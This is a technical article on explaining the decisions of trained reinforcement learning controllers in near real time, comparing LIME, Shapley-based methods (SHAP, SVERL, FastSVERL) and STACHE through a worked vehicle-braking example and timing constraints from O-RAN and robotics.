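# Explaining the decisions of trained reinforcement learning controllers in near real time

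## Control loops, trained policies and the time available for an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later scores are higher. Engineers use it to build controllers, which are programs that steer a vessel, brake a vehicle or share out radio capacity, making a new decision many times a second. The finished controller is usually a neural network, a very large formula full of fitted numbers. The formula produces an action without giving a reason for it, and reading the numbers one by one would not reveal the reason.

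Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons for a trained controller's decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. An engineer reading yesterday's logs can wait an hour for an explanation, but someone supervising the controller while it runs cannot, because the vehicle keeps moving while the explainer (the program that produces the explanation) is still working.

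### The loop, and what training leaves behind

At each step $t$, a controller observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings, such as a position and a speed, and takes an action $a_t$. In continuous control, the action is a real-valued quantity such as thrust or braking force. The environment, meaning everything outside the controller, then moves to a new state that depends partly on the action, and the loop repeats. During training, the controller also receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that encodes what the designers want. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions.

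Training searches for a policy with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. In a loop that runs 30 times a second, those delays are 3.3 and 17 seconds.

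Discounting is one way to set a decision horizon, the stretch of future time over which an action's consequences matter. A robot picking up a block finishes at some step $T$, but a controller that keeps a ship on course has no final step. Its sum of rewards therefore has infinitely many terms, and $\gamma$ must stay below 1 to keep the sum finite.

The state-value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when following $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Many training methods learn an approximation of one of these functions, called a critic, and use it to judge which actions the policy should take more often. A critic could help an explainer, since the difference between $Q$ for braking and $Q$ for coasting estimates how much worse coasting would have been. However, that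 difference combines all future rewards into one number, so it does not show what the bad outcome would have been.

Deployed controllers often omit the critic because the policy can run without it. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) lists the models that a reinforcement learning method may contain besides the policy: a value function, a model of how the environment evolves, and a model of the reward. An operator who buys a finished controller may receive none of these. The reward function may be in the supplier's training code, the simulator may belong to another company, and the training data may no longer exist. The operator then has only the trained policy, a network that maps states to actions, and uses it unchanged.

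Explanations for such a network have to be post hoc. Saulières uses the term for explanations that come after the learning phase and do not depend on the policy being readable. Some post hoc methods are model-agnostic, which means they treat the policy as a black box, feed it states and observe its outputs. Others rely on a particular type of policy and may need access to its internals, which a supplier can withhold.

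*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that keeps its critic. A large, slow network proposes several candidate sequences of movements. A small network then edits each candidate using the latest camera images, and the critic scores the original and edited sequences and picks the one with the highest score. An explainer could read those scores without extra computation, because the controller already produces them. It would also have to account for a decision that more than one network helped to make.

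### Two clocks

An explanation is near real time if it arrives while somebody can still act on the decision it concerns. That deadline varies with the controller's step, which is the interval between one decision and the next, and with the time a person needs to read the explanation, decide whether to object, and act.

The O-RAN specifications give official timing ranges for mobile network controllers that run at several speeds. They are open specifications for building a radio access network, the part of a mobile network that communicates with phones, from different makers' components. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) gives the near-real-time range as 10 milliseconds to 1 second and classes anything slower as non-real-time. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the current text of the specification, lists near-real-time loops at around 10 ms or more and non-real-time loops at 1 s or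 more, while radio scheduling and similar loops can run below 10 ms. It also states that all these timings depend on the use case, so one second marks the start of the non-real-time category but is not a strict limit on near-real-time loops.

These times apply to control, not explanation. A controller that decides every 10 ms makes 500 decisions in the five seconds someone might spend reading a sentence. ETSI also states that, for a system to be stable, the slower management loop should take significantly longer than the fast loop for the same use case. This rule seems to carry over to people, because a person who reads explanations and intervenes acts as a slower outer loop. By this analogy, the person doesn't need to keep pace with the controller, and an explainer doesn't need to comment on every step.

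In some robots, one pass through the control network already takes longer than a control step. These robots use vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The robot of Dong and colleagues takes a new command every 33 ms (30 times a second), but one pass through its network takes about 67 ms. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, report the same 33 ms step for a two-armed robot, whose network they tuned on demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning. A pass through that network takes about 99 ms, communication with a remote server adds about 40 ms and data handling another 30 ms, for a total of roughly 170 ms, or five control steps.

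Both systems compensate by planning in chunks. The network outputs a sequence of future actions, and the robot executes one chunk while the network computes the next. Jiang and colleagues' robot executes 25 actions per chunk, about 0.83 s of motion. Its commands change every 33 ms, but the network makes a new plan only a little more than once a second, so an explainer of those plans has the longer interval to work with.

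Chunking also complicates what needs explaining, because by the time an action runs, the observation behind it is several steps old. An explainer that pairs the current movement with the current camera image is therefore using the wrong image. In Dong and colleagues' formal account, a delay of $k$ steps makes the action at time $t$ a function of $s_{t-k}$, and the process is no longer Markovian in $s_t$, meaning that the current state alone no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. The delay also hurts control. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated manipulation tasks, a policy acting naively on old observations succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time with a delay of five steps and 68.3 per cent with a delay of twenty.

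A person who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read a twenty-word sentence, before making any decision or moving a hand. Vouros, who writes with human operators in mind, counts time limits among the constraints that an explanation has to respect, and warns that lengthy explanations can make a system unacceptable where people must respond promptly. Faster computing does not shorten reading time, so an explainer that produces a paragraph in 5 ms delays the person more than one that takes half a second to highlight a single word.

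### A braking rule as a running example

Consider a vehicle at distance $d$ from a stop line, moving at speed $v$, with the policy

$$a = -\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, negative because the vehicle is braking. The rule comes from school mechanics. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, and setting that distance equal to $d$ gives the formula. At 20 m and 8 m/s the vehicle brakes at $64/40 = 1.6$ m/s² and stops after $8/1.6 = 5$ s, exactly at the line. If the controller applies the rule afresh every 0.1 s, it makes fifty decisions on the way, and with exact sensing and brakes every one of them comes out at 1.6 m/s².

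This policy was written by hand so that a reader can check every explanation of it with pencil and paper. It stands in for a trained network, which would not allow such a check. Suppose an explainer gives the 20 m distance to the line as the reason the vehicle is braking at 1.6 m/s². At the same distance but a speed of 2 m/s, the vehicle would brake at only 0.1 m/s², so distance cannot be the whole reason.

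The rule also shows that without the reward function, the engineer's aim is lost. An engineer who had to stop at the line would arrive at this formula by penalising only the peak deceleration, or by penalising the square of the deceleration summed over the distance travelled. The policy is identical in both cases, so testing it cannot reveal which aim the engineer had.

In other respects, the stand-in is easier to explain than a robot's controller. It has two inputs instead of camera images, and running it takes almost no computation. Its output is also sensible only within limits. At 8 m/s and 2 m from the line, it would output a deceleration of 16 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

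An explanation of the first decision that arrives late, however accurate, describes the vehicle when it was 20 m from the line and travelling at 8 m/s.

| Delay of the explanation | Actual speed | Actual distance to the line | Travelled since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 7.84 m/s | 19.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 1 s | 6.4 m/s | 12.8 m | 7.2 m |
| 2.5 s | 4 m/s | 5 m | 15 m |
| 10 s | 0 | 0 | 20 m |

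A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters here, since the explanation describes the vehicle's state about 0.8 m back. A large language model can take ten seconds to write out its explanation, and by then the vehicle has been standing at the line for five seconds. Delays between these two are more awkward. After one second, the explanation still gives the right braking figure, because the rule happens to hold it constant, but the distance and speed given as reasons are out of date.

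The time left for acting can be much shorter than the manoeuvre. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 5 m short of the line and the controller's sensors have missed them. The explanation "stopping at the line" would alert a supervisor that something is wrong. To stop the vehicle before the pedestrian with emergency braking of 8 m/s², the supervisor must brake within 2.2 s of the first decision. At 2.2 s, the vehicle is 6.25 m from the line, travelling at about 4.5 m/s, and needs 1.25 m to stop. The supervisor could not take in a twenty-word explanation in that time, even if the explainer produced it instantly.

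### What an explanation has to satisfy

An explanation must be computed, delivered, read and responded to while there is still time to act. When the policy is a neural network, computing time depends heavily on how often the explainer runs the policy. At 67 ms a pass, testing a hundred altered inputs one after another takes 6.7 s, although hardware that handles many inputs at once can cut that considerably.

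An explanation also has to cover the decision horizon. The controller brakes now because of the line five seconds ahead, and an explanation of the current step alone would omit that reason. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain a sequence of actions, compared with 176 that explain a policy as a whole and 90 that explain a single action.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. When a separate, readable model supplies the explanation, Vouros requires that model to reproduce the agent's responses accurately and to identify the features that really affect them, at least for cases close to the one being explained. The claim about the 20 m sounds reasonable and gets the action right, but it doesn't identify the features that really affected the action.

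Adaptation also matters because conditions change while the controller runs. Suppose that one second into the stop, a lorry backs up to the line and the vehicle must stop 4 m earlier. The distance drops from 12.8 m to 8.8 m, and the rule now brakes at 2.3 m/s². An explanation prepared at the start is now wrong about both the state and the action. A road surface or the traffic on a network can also change gradually over weeks, and an explainer fitted to the old conditions will become out of date.

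Non-interference, the fifth demand, means that the controller chooses the same actions at the same times whether or not the explainer is running. Jiang and colleagues attached a small prediction module to a policy that needs about 35 ms per pass, and the module added about 3 ms. The module is not an explainer, and it alters the policy's inputs on purpose, but it shows roughly how much delay even a light addition can cause. An explainer that requests a hundred extra passes on the controller's own processor would make the controller late. A supervisor who reads an explanation and then brakes does not violate this demand, because the supervisor, rather than the explainer, has overruled the controller.

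These demands can conflict. More queries usually make an explanation more faithful but take more time. A forecast of the whole stop takes fifty steps at 0.1 s each, and an error in an early step feeds into all the later ones. Text that refreshes ten times a second keeps up with the vehicle but changes too fast to read. Moving the explainer to a separate computer protects the controller's timing but adds a transmission delay, which for the two-armed robot's server was already longer than a control step.

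Published comparisons are of limited help in choosing among these trade-offs. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey points to one benchmark that measures fidelity, stability and computation time together, for methods that score the importance of inputs. For most other methods, users will probably have to measure on their own controller how much fidelity they lose with a faster explanation.

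## Explaining one action by probing the policy with altered inputs

An operator with only the trained policy can run it on chosen inputs. For the braking rule, one run at 20 m and 2 m/s showed that distance alone does not explain the braking, without the reward function or a simulator. An exploration-based explainer does this systematically by altering the policy's inputs according to a stated rule and reporting how the action changes. The phrase "principled exploration" has no settled meaning. Here it covers both combining the results of many probes under explicit axioms and searching every state in a defined neighbourhood.

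In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying out actions during training to find which ones earn the most reward, rather than probing a policy with altered inputs. A trained policy no longer explores in this sense. It may brake early because braking late took the vehicle over the line thousands of trials ago, but the network keeps no record of those trials, and the training logs may be gone. An explainer may therefore be unable to trace the early braking to those trials, even if they caused it, but it can probe how the policy responds now.

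### LIME: a straight line around the current state

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Most of their examples classify text or images, but the method works on any model that outputs a number, including an acceleration. LIME draws altered inputs $z$ around the current input $x$, runs the model $f$ on each, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, by minimising

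$$\sum_{z} w_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2, \qquad w_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ measures how far $z$ is from $x$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A cap on how many inputs $g$ may use keeps it short enough to read.

The explanation of an action can change a good deal with the range of the samples, even when the policy stays the same. For the braking rule at 20 m and 8 m/s, a linear fit over a very narrow neighbourhood has slopes of −0.4 m/s² for each extra metre per second and +0.08 m/s² for each extra metre (positive meaning less braking). If the samples are instead the four states that lie 10 m nearer or further and 4 m/s slower or faster, all with equal weight, the best linear fit has slopes of −0.53 and +0.13. At the current state, this second fit predicts 2.67 m/s² of braking, where the rule gives 1.6.

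Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, so they suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation has its own sources of uncertainty. LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different coefficients. On a live display, a supervisor could mistake that variation for a change in the controller.

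Each sample requires one run of the model. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to run 5,000 samples through a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around 10 minutes to explain one image classification by a large neural network. Dong and colleagues' robot takes 67 ms per pass, so 5,000 passes in sequence would take more than five minutes.

### Shapley values: sharing out the change in the action

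Unlike LIME's slopes, which describe the effects of small changes in the inputs, Shapley values divide the 1.6 m/s² between speed and distance. Someone must first choose a reference action for comparison.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the idea with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and another holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can pass one alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third, whatever its size. To explain a policy, the inputs become the players and the action becomes the payoff. Let $F$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $u(C)$ be the action when only the inputs in the subset $C$ have their current values and the others count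 as missing. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(C\cup\{i\})-u(C)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the action when input $i$ joins the subset. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which the inputs could join.

Take as the baseline a vehicle 40 m from the line at 4 m/s. The braking rule then gives four actions, in m/s²:

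| | 4 m/s | 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 20 m | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Raising the speed before shortening the distance changes the action by −0.6, and raising it afterwards changes the action by −1.2, so speed contributes −0.9 on average. The corresponding changes for distance are −0.2 and −0.8, which average −0.5. The two contributions sum to −1.4, the full change in the action from −0.2 to −1.6. Distance accounts for a little over a third of that change, although the faulty explanation in the previous section gave it as the whole reason.

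Four axioms single out this way of dividing the change:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to $u(F)-u(\emptyset)$, the gap between the actual action and the comparison.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every subset get the same contribution.
- Nullity: an input that makes no difference to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its contributions are the same mixture of theirs.

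Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four axioms. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this result to machine learning under the name SHAP and showed that LIME, with its usual hand-picked weights, violates at least one of the properties they require. However, the division is unique only for a given $u$, and the axioms don't specify what it means for a speed to be "missing". Much of the disagreement about Shapley explanations is about how to define this.

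### Baselines and impossible states

If the baseline is instead 40 m and 12 m/s, where the rule brakes at 1.8 m/s², distance contributes −1.3 and speed contributes +1.5. Speed is now a reason to brake less, because 8 m/s is slower than 12 m/s. Both attributions are correct, but they use different baselines, so a viewer who isn't shown the baseline has to guess what the action is being compared with.

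Most applications compare the action with an average over many states instead of a single baseline. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applies SHAP to a trained controller that drives a simulated vehicle under changing speed limits. The controller has seven inputs, and its action ranges from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration). At one point on the test route, the average action was 0.08 and the actual action was about 1.0. The current speed limit contributed +1.45, the vehicle's speed +0.78 and its previous acceleration +0.09, so the other four inputs together must have contributed about −1.4. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the vehicle accelerates fully mainly because the speed limit is high. This seems fair, but a supervisor who saw only the largest contribution would not know how much other inputs lowered the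 action. They also found that the controller tends to maintain its previous acceleration, and traced this to a penalty on jerky driving in the reward. An operator could observe this tendency but would need the reward function to identify that cause.

An average still requires a rule for filling in missing inputs. Suppose the log contains only two states, 40 m at 4 m/s and 20 m at 8 m/s, which occur equally often. The marginal approach fills in a missing speed with any logged speed, whatever the distance. The conditional approach uses only speeds logged at that distance.

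| Comparison | Starting action | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, 4 m/s | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 40 m, 12 m/s | −1.8 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| Log average, marginal | −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Log average, conditional | −0.9 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The conditional approach gives the two numbers equal credit because either one is enough to identify the logged state, and hence the action. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, then offer independence between inputs as an optional assumption that makes it easier to compute. Beechey and colleagues point out that conditional values can credit an input the policy ignores if it varies with one the policy uses. They add that marginal values give an ignored input zero, but require running the policy on combinations of inputs that may not correspond to any valid state.

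Suppose the braking controller has a third input, the time to the line at the present speed, which is 2.5 s at 20 m and 8 m/s. Changing only the speed to 4 m/s then describes a vehicle 20 m from the line, moving at 4 m/s and due there in 2.5 s. That state is impossible, but a neural network would still output an acceleration for it. Even without the third input, mixing values from different moments of a single stop can pair 2 m, from the end, with 8 m/s, from the start. The average then includes the rule's output for that state, an unusable 16 m/s². In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) give the same warning about policies for image-based games, noting that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs and that crude masking may create states unlike any it met in training. They adopt the conditional approach.

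The conditional approach is odd in its own way, because it gives every input a contribution of zero when the action never changes in the log. The rule in the running example brakes at 1.6 m/s² throughout the stop, so if the log holds only that stop, the average action is −1.6 whichever inputs are missing. Shapley values computed this way explain departures from the policy's usual action, and here there are none. Qian and colleagues found negligible attributions for one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents, which took a single action throughout its recorded games.

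### Exact values, samples and gradients

An exact calculation needs $u$ for every subset of inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. The seven inputs used by Liessner and colleagues have 128 subsets. Thirty inputs have over a billion, and evaluating them at one millisecond each would take about twelve days. Each subset may also need its own average over many background states.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, replaces the full sum with a regression. It runs the policy on a selection of subsets and fits one number per input so that the numbers for the inputs in $C$ add up, as nearly as possible, to $u(C)-u(\emptyset)$. A subset gets the weight

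$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

which is largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes this as a local linear approximation fitted to masked inputs, which makes KernelSHAP a close relative of LIME with different samples and weights. As *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out, the regression returns the exact values if it uses all the subsets. With fewer it returns an estimate. People call both results "SHAP values", so anyone reading a chart of them should find out how many subsets went in.

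Gradient attribution uses the network's derivative with respect to each input. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives at once, so the method needs no subsets. For the braking rule, the derivatives are the slopes of −0.4 and +0.08 that LIME finds in a very narrow neighbourhood. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the current input and multiplying each average by the change in that input. From 40 m and 4 m/s, this gives −0.86 for speed and −0.54 for distance, which are close to the Shapley values and again add up to −1.4. Using only five points along the line gives −0.86 and −0.53. However, the method normally needs access to the network's internals.

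Engineers can use both kinds of attribution on one controller. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for an industrial compressed-air system. It uses SHAP alongside gradients to rank the inputs overall, plot how an input's contribution varies with its value, and break down single decisions.

The most direct speed comparison comes from a mobile network. In *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), Basaran and Dressler timed explainers for a model that predicts data traffic. The model runs inside the near-real-time controller of an O-RAN network, though it is not a reinforcement learning policy. Combining attention weights (scores internal to the model) with integrated gradients at five points took 2.8 ms per explanation, on top of about 5 ms for the prediction. SHAP with 16 samples took about 15 ms, timed offline, and its values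 varied somewhat from run to run. The gradient method also scored higher on fidelity in 99 per cent of the time windows. That result deserves some caution, because the fidelity score measures how well a linear model built from the attributions matches the predictor near the current input. This suits gradients, which are local slopes, better than Shapley values, which describe the change from a baseline that may be far away.

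### SVERL: behaviour, outcome and prediction

The explanations so far attribute the policy's choice of action to its inputs. The same inputs can also explain other quantities, and confusing these quantities leads to wrong conclusions. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), separates three: behaviour, which is the choice of action; outcome, which is the return the policy actually goes on to receive; and prediction, which is an estimate of that return. An earlier version, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), argued that previous uses of Shapley values in the field were incorrect or incomplete.

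In their example, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction it turns right, although the road to the left is just as short. At the second junction it must turn left to stay on the map. Each action reduces the return by 1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

- For behaviour at the first junction, direction and distance each contribute 0.25 to the probability of turning right, which rises from an average of 0.5 to 1.
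- For outcome at the first junction, both contribute zero, because a vehicle that ignored the sign would arrive just as soon. At the second junction a random turn would cut the expected return from 9 to 4, and each input contributes 2.5.
- For prediction at the first junction, each contributes −0.25, because seeing that sign lowers the estimated return from the average of 8.5 to 8.

So an input can determine the vehicle's action without affecting its performance. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a value function. This explains the function's prediction, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such results as reasons for the action.

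The three targets also require different things from the operator. Explaining behaviour requires the policy and a record of the states it visits, which an operator can collect. Explaining prediction requires a critic or another estimate of return. Explaining outcome requires rewards and either a simulator or suitable logged experience, because it depends on what would happen if the policy acted on partial information in one state and normally everywhere else. If a purchased controller comes with only the policy, the operator can explain only its behaviour.

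### FastSVERL: training a network to produce the attributions

Exact SVERL values are as expensive as any other Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by amortisation: they do the expensive work once, in training a network that afterwards outputs the contributions for any state in a single pass. Their method, FastSVERL, first trains a helper network to estimate $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when only the inputs in $C$ are available. The helper sees states with some inputs blanked out and learns to predict the policy's action probability from the rest. Since it cannot tell apart states that look alike after blanking, the best it can do is predict their average, which is the quantity wanted. A second network, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, then minimises

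$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\tilde\pi_s^a(C)-\tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big]^2$$

States are sampled by running the policy, actions uniformly from the possible ones, and subsets according to KernelSHAP's weights. The outputs $\hat\phi_i$ may not satisfy efficiency, so a final step divides any shortfall equally among the inputs.

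The braking example shows why the equal split works, with the acceleration in place of a probability. With two inputs, the loss is computed only for speed alone or distance alone. A perfectly trained network would therefore output −0.6 and −0.2, the changes that each input makes by itself from the baseline of 40 m and 4 m/s. These sum to −0.8, which leaves −0.6 of the total change of −1.4 to be split equally. Adding −0.3 to each output gives −0.9 and −0.5, the exact Shapley values.

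Beechey and Şimşek could check accuracy only where exact values were computable. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error at that threshold would put a typical value off by about 0.1, which is not small beside contributions of 0.25. Errors in the helper network carried over into the attributions. In Hypercube, a grid world of adjustable size, the training needed grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of inputs. The largest Mastermind game had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, and the attribution network settled after about 710,000 training updates, much as it did with 24 inputs. They note that settling does not prove accuracy, because the network is fitting the helper's estimates and nobody can compute the true values at that size.

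They also tried replacing the helper with single random samples of matching states. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact values. They did not record computing times, so the claim of real-time use is based only on the single pass.

All of these experiments use discrete actions. For a continuous controller the quantity to explain has to change first, because the probability of braking at exactly 1.6 m/s² is zero. Substituting the probability density would not help much. A policy whose braking varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² has a peak density of about 4 in those units and 0.04 in cm/s², so every contribution would shrink a hundredfold with a change of units. Beechey and colleagues attribute the mean action $\mu(s)$ instead. The loss becomes

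$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\tilde\mu_s(C)-\tilde\mu_s(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\Big]^2$$

where $\tilde\mu_s(C)$ is the average mean action over states that match $s$ on the inputs in $C$. The network no longer takes an action as input, the uniform draw over actions disappears, and the final correction uses $\mu(s)$. A vessel with thrust and rudder would need a separate set of contributions for each. The formulation assumes a policy that scatters its actions around one mean with a fixed spread. For a policy equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the mean action would be to hit it.

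Real-valued states are harder to handle than real-valued actions. The conditional average needs logged states that share a given speed, but a log of sensor readings may contain no two that are exactly alike. A model has to fill the gaps, and its errors would affect every attribution. Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge, and Beechey and colleagues leave out a worked continuous example for the same reason. Outcome explanations would also be much less informative. If the braking controller used the baseline's −0.2 for a single step of 0.1 s, it would brake at 1.66 m/s² in the next step and still stop the vehicle at the line.

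### STACHE: exact search for the nearest change of action

Attributions give scores, but a supervisor may prefer to know what would have changed the decision. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for that answer exhaustively. It requires a deterministic policy, discrete actions, and a state made up of discrete variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus one for each categorical variable that differs. From the current state, the search runs the policy on every state one step away, then on states two steps away, and so on, continuing only through states where the action stays the same.

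The connected set of states that share the action is the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, and each shows how the state would have had to differ for the action to change. The search runs the policy on every state it reports, so the results don't depend on a fitted model. A shortened version stops at the first distance where the action changes, and Elashkin and Grumberg prove that it finds all the minimal counterfactuals and nothing else. Every state closer than the nearest counterfactual has the original action, so none of them can block the search.

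They tested it on Taxi, a grid game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. For a well-trained policy about to pick up the passenger, the region contained 3 states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. When the same policy was driving south, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy that drove the wrong way had a region of one state. A small region can therefore mean that the policy is properly precise or that it is confused, and someone who understands the task has to judge which. The states in a region also may not be reachable in normal operation, so this method too has the problem of impossible inputs.

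Real-valued inputs cannot be enumerated, because there is no smallest step from 8 m/s to the next speed and any interval contains infinitely many speeds. Real-valued actions also make it unclear what counts as an unchanged action, since at 8.01 m/s the braking rule already outputs a slightly different value, 1.604 m/s². An engineer could impose a grid and a tolerance, counting any braking between 1.4 and 1.8 m/s² as the same action, but the choice of grid then affects which input looks critical. With steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, one step in speed changes the action, while a change in distance alone takes three steps. With speed steps of 0.1 m/s, a change in speed alone takes five steps, and the nearest counterfactuals include 17 m at the original speed. The guarantee would hold only at the grid points, and seven inputs with a hundred levels each would have $10^{14}$ of them, though the shortened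 search might visit few.

### What probing can establish about one action

A single probe is a controlled experiment on the policy. Its result does not depend on averages or axioms, and one run can be enough to refute a false reason for an action. An exact search can certify that no altered state within a given distance changes the action. Shapley values summarise many such experiments and depend on the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs. Beechey and colleagues caution that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, although people easily assume they do.

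The values for one state also do not let a supervisor work out what the policy will do in the next. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue in *From Explainability to Interpretability* that local Shapley explanations in general may build trust by agreeing with intuition, but do not enable users to reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour. For example, a supervisor could not tell from contributions of −0.9 and −0.5 at 20 m and 8 m/s that the rule would brake at 1.8 m/s² at 10 m and 6 m/s.

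Probing can also alter only the inputs that the policy receives. No input represents the pedestrian whom the sensors missed, so the explainer cannot test the pedestrian's effect on the action. Speed would still contribute −0.9 and distance −0.5, as they would on an empty road.

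## Why explanations of single actions do not add up over a continuing task

Two and a half seconds into the stop, the vehicle is 5 m from the line and travelling at 4 m/s, and the rule still brakes at 1.6 m/s². Its Shapley attribution, however, has changed completely. Against the baseline of 40 m and 4 m/s, speed contributed −0.9 to the first decision and distance −0.5. Now speed contributes nothing, because it equals the baseline speed, and distance contributes the full −1.4. One unchanged manoeuvre has received two different explanations, and the numbers keep moving until the vehicle stops:

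| Time | Distance | Speed | Action | Speed's contribution | Distance's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 8 m/s | −1.6 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 s | 12.8 m | 6.4 m/s | −1.6 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 4 m/s | −1.6 | 0 | −1.40 |
| 3.75 s | 1.25 m | 2 m/s | −1.6 | +2.48 | −3.88 |

Every row is correct. By the last row, speed has become a reason to brake less, because a vehicle travelling at the baseline speed 1.25 m from the line would have to brake at 6.4 m/s².

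Averaging the attributions makes the problem worse. Over all fifty decisions, speed contributes an average of +15.4 m/s² and distance −16.8 m/s², although the vehicle never brakes at more than 1.6 m/s². About two thirds of speed's average comes from the final decision, when the vehicle is 8 mm from the line. The calculation compares it with a vehicle at the same spot travelling at 4 m/s, which would have to brake at 1,000 m/s² to stop at the line.

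### What a single step leaves out

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the origins of the field, when many explanation methods were built for classifiers, which make a single decision. Applied to a policy network, feature attribution can show which inputs influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent will deal with the consequences. Classical planning programs do better because they can record causal links, which state what each action in a plan is for, while a trained policy keeps no such record.

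In the braking example, an attribution can give the distance to the line a score of −0.5, but that score does not express the purpose of braking, which is to be standing still at the line.

An action's effects can also appear late. If the vehicle coasts for the first second, nothing looks wrong, but it then has to brake at 2.7 m/s² for the rest of the way. Gozlan and Goldman (2026) argue in *SPOTting the Future* that attribution at a single time step cannot reveal a poor decision whose impact emerges only later. They make this argument about traffic signals, where an operator must decide whether to follow a controller's recommendation or override it.

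Some actions matter only in combination. Missing one 0.1 s braking step at the start raises the braking needed afterwards from 1.6 to 1.67 m/s², which nobody would notice. Missing ten steps raises it to 2.7 m/s², and missing twenty raises it to 8 m/s², the limit of emergency braking. An explainer that scores those twenty decisions one at a time could rate them all as trivial.

A continuing task is also harder to explain because it has no natural point at which to look back. When a game ends, an explainer can start from the result and work out which moves led to it. With a ship's controller, someone has to choose where to cut the record, and a bad choice separates actions from their effects.

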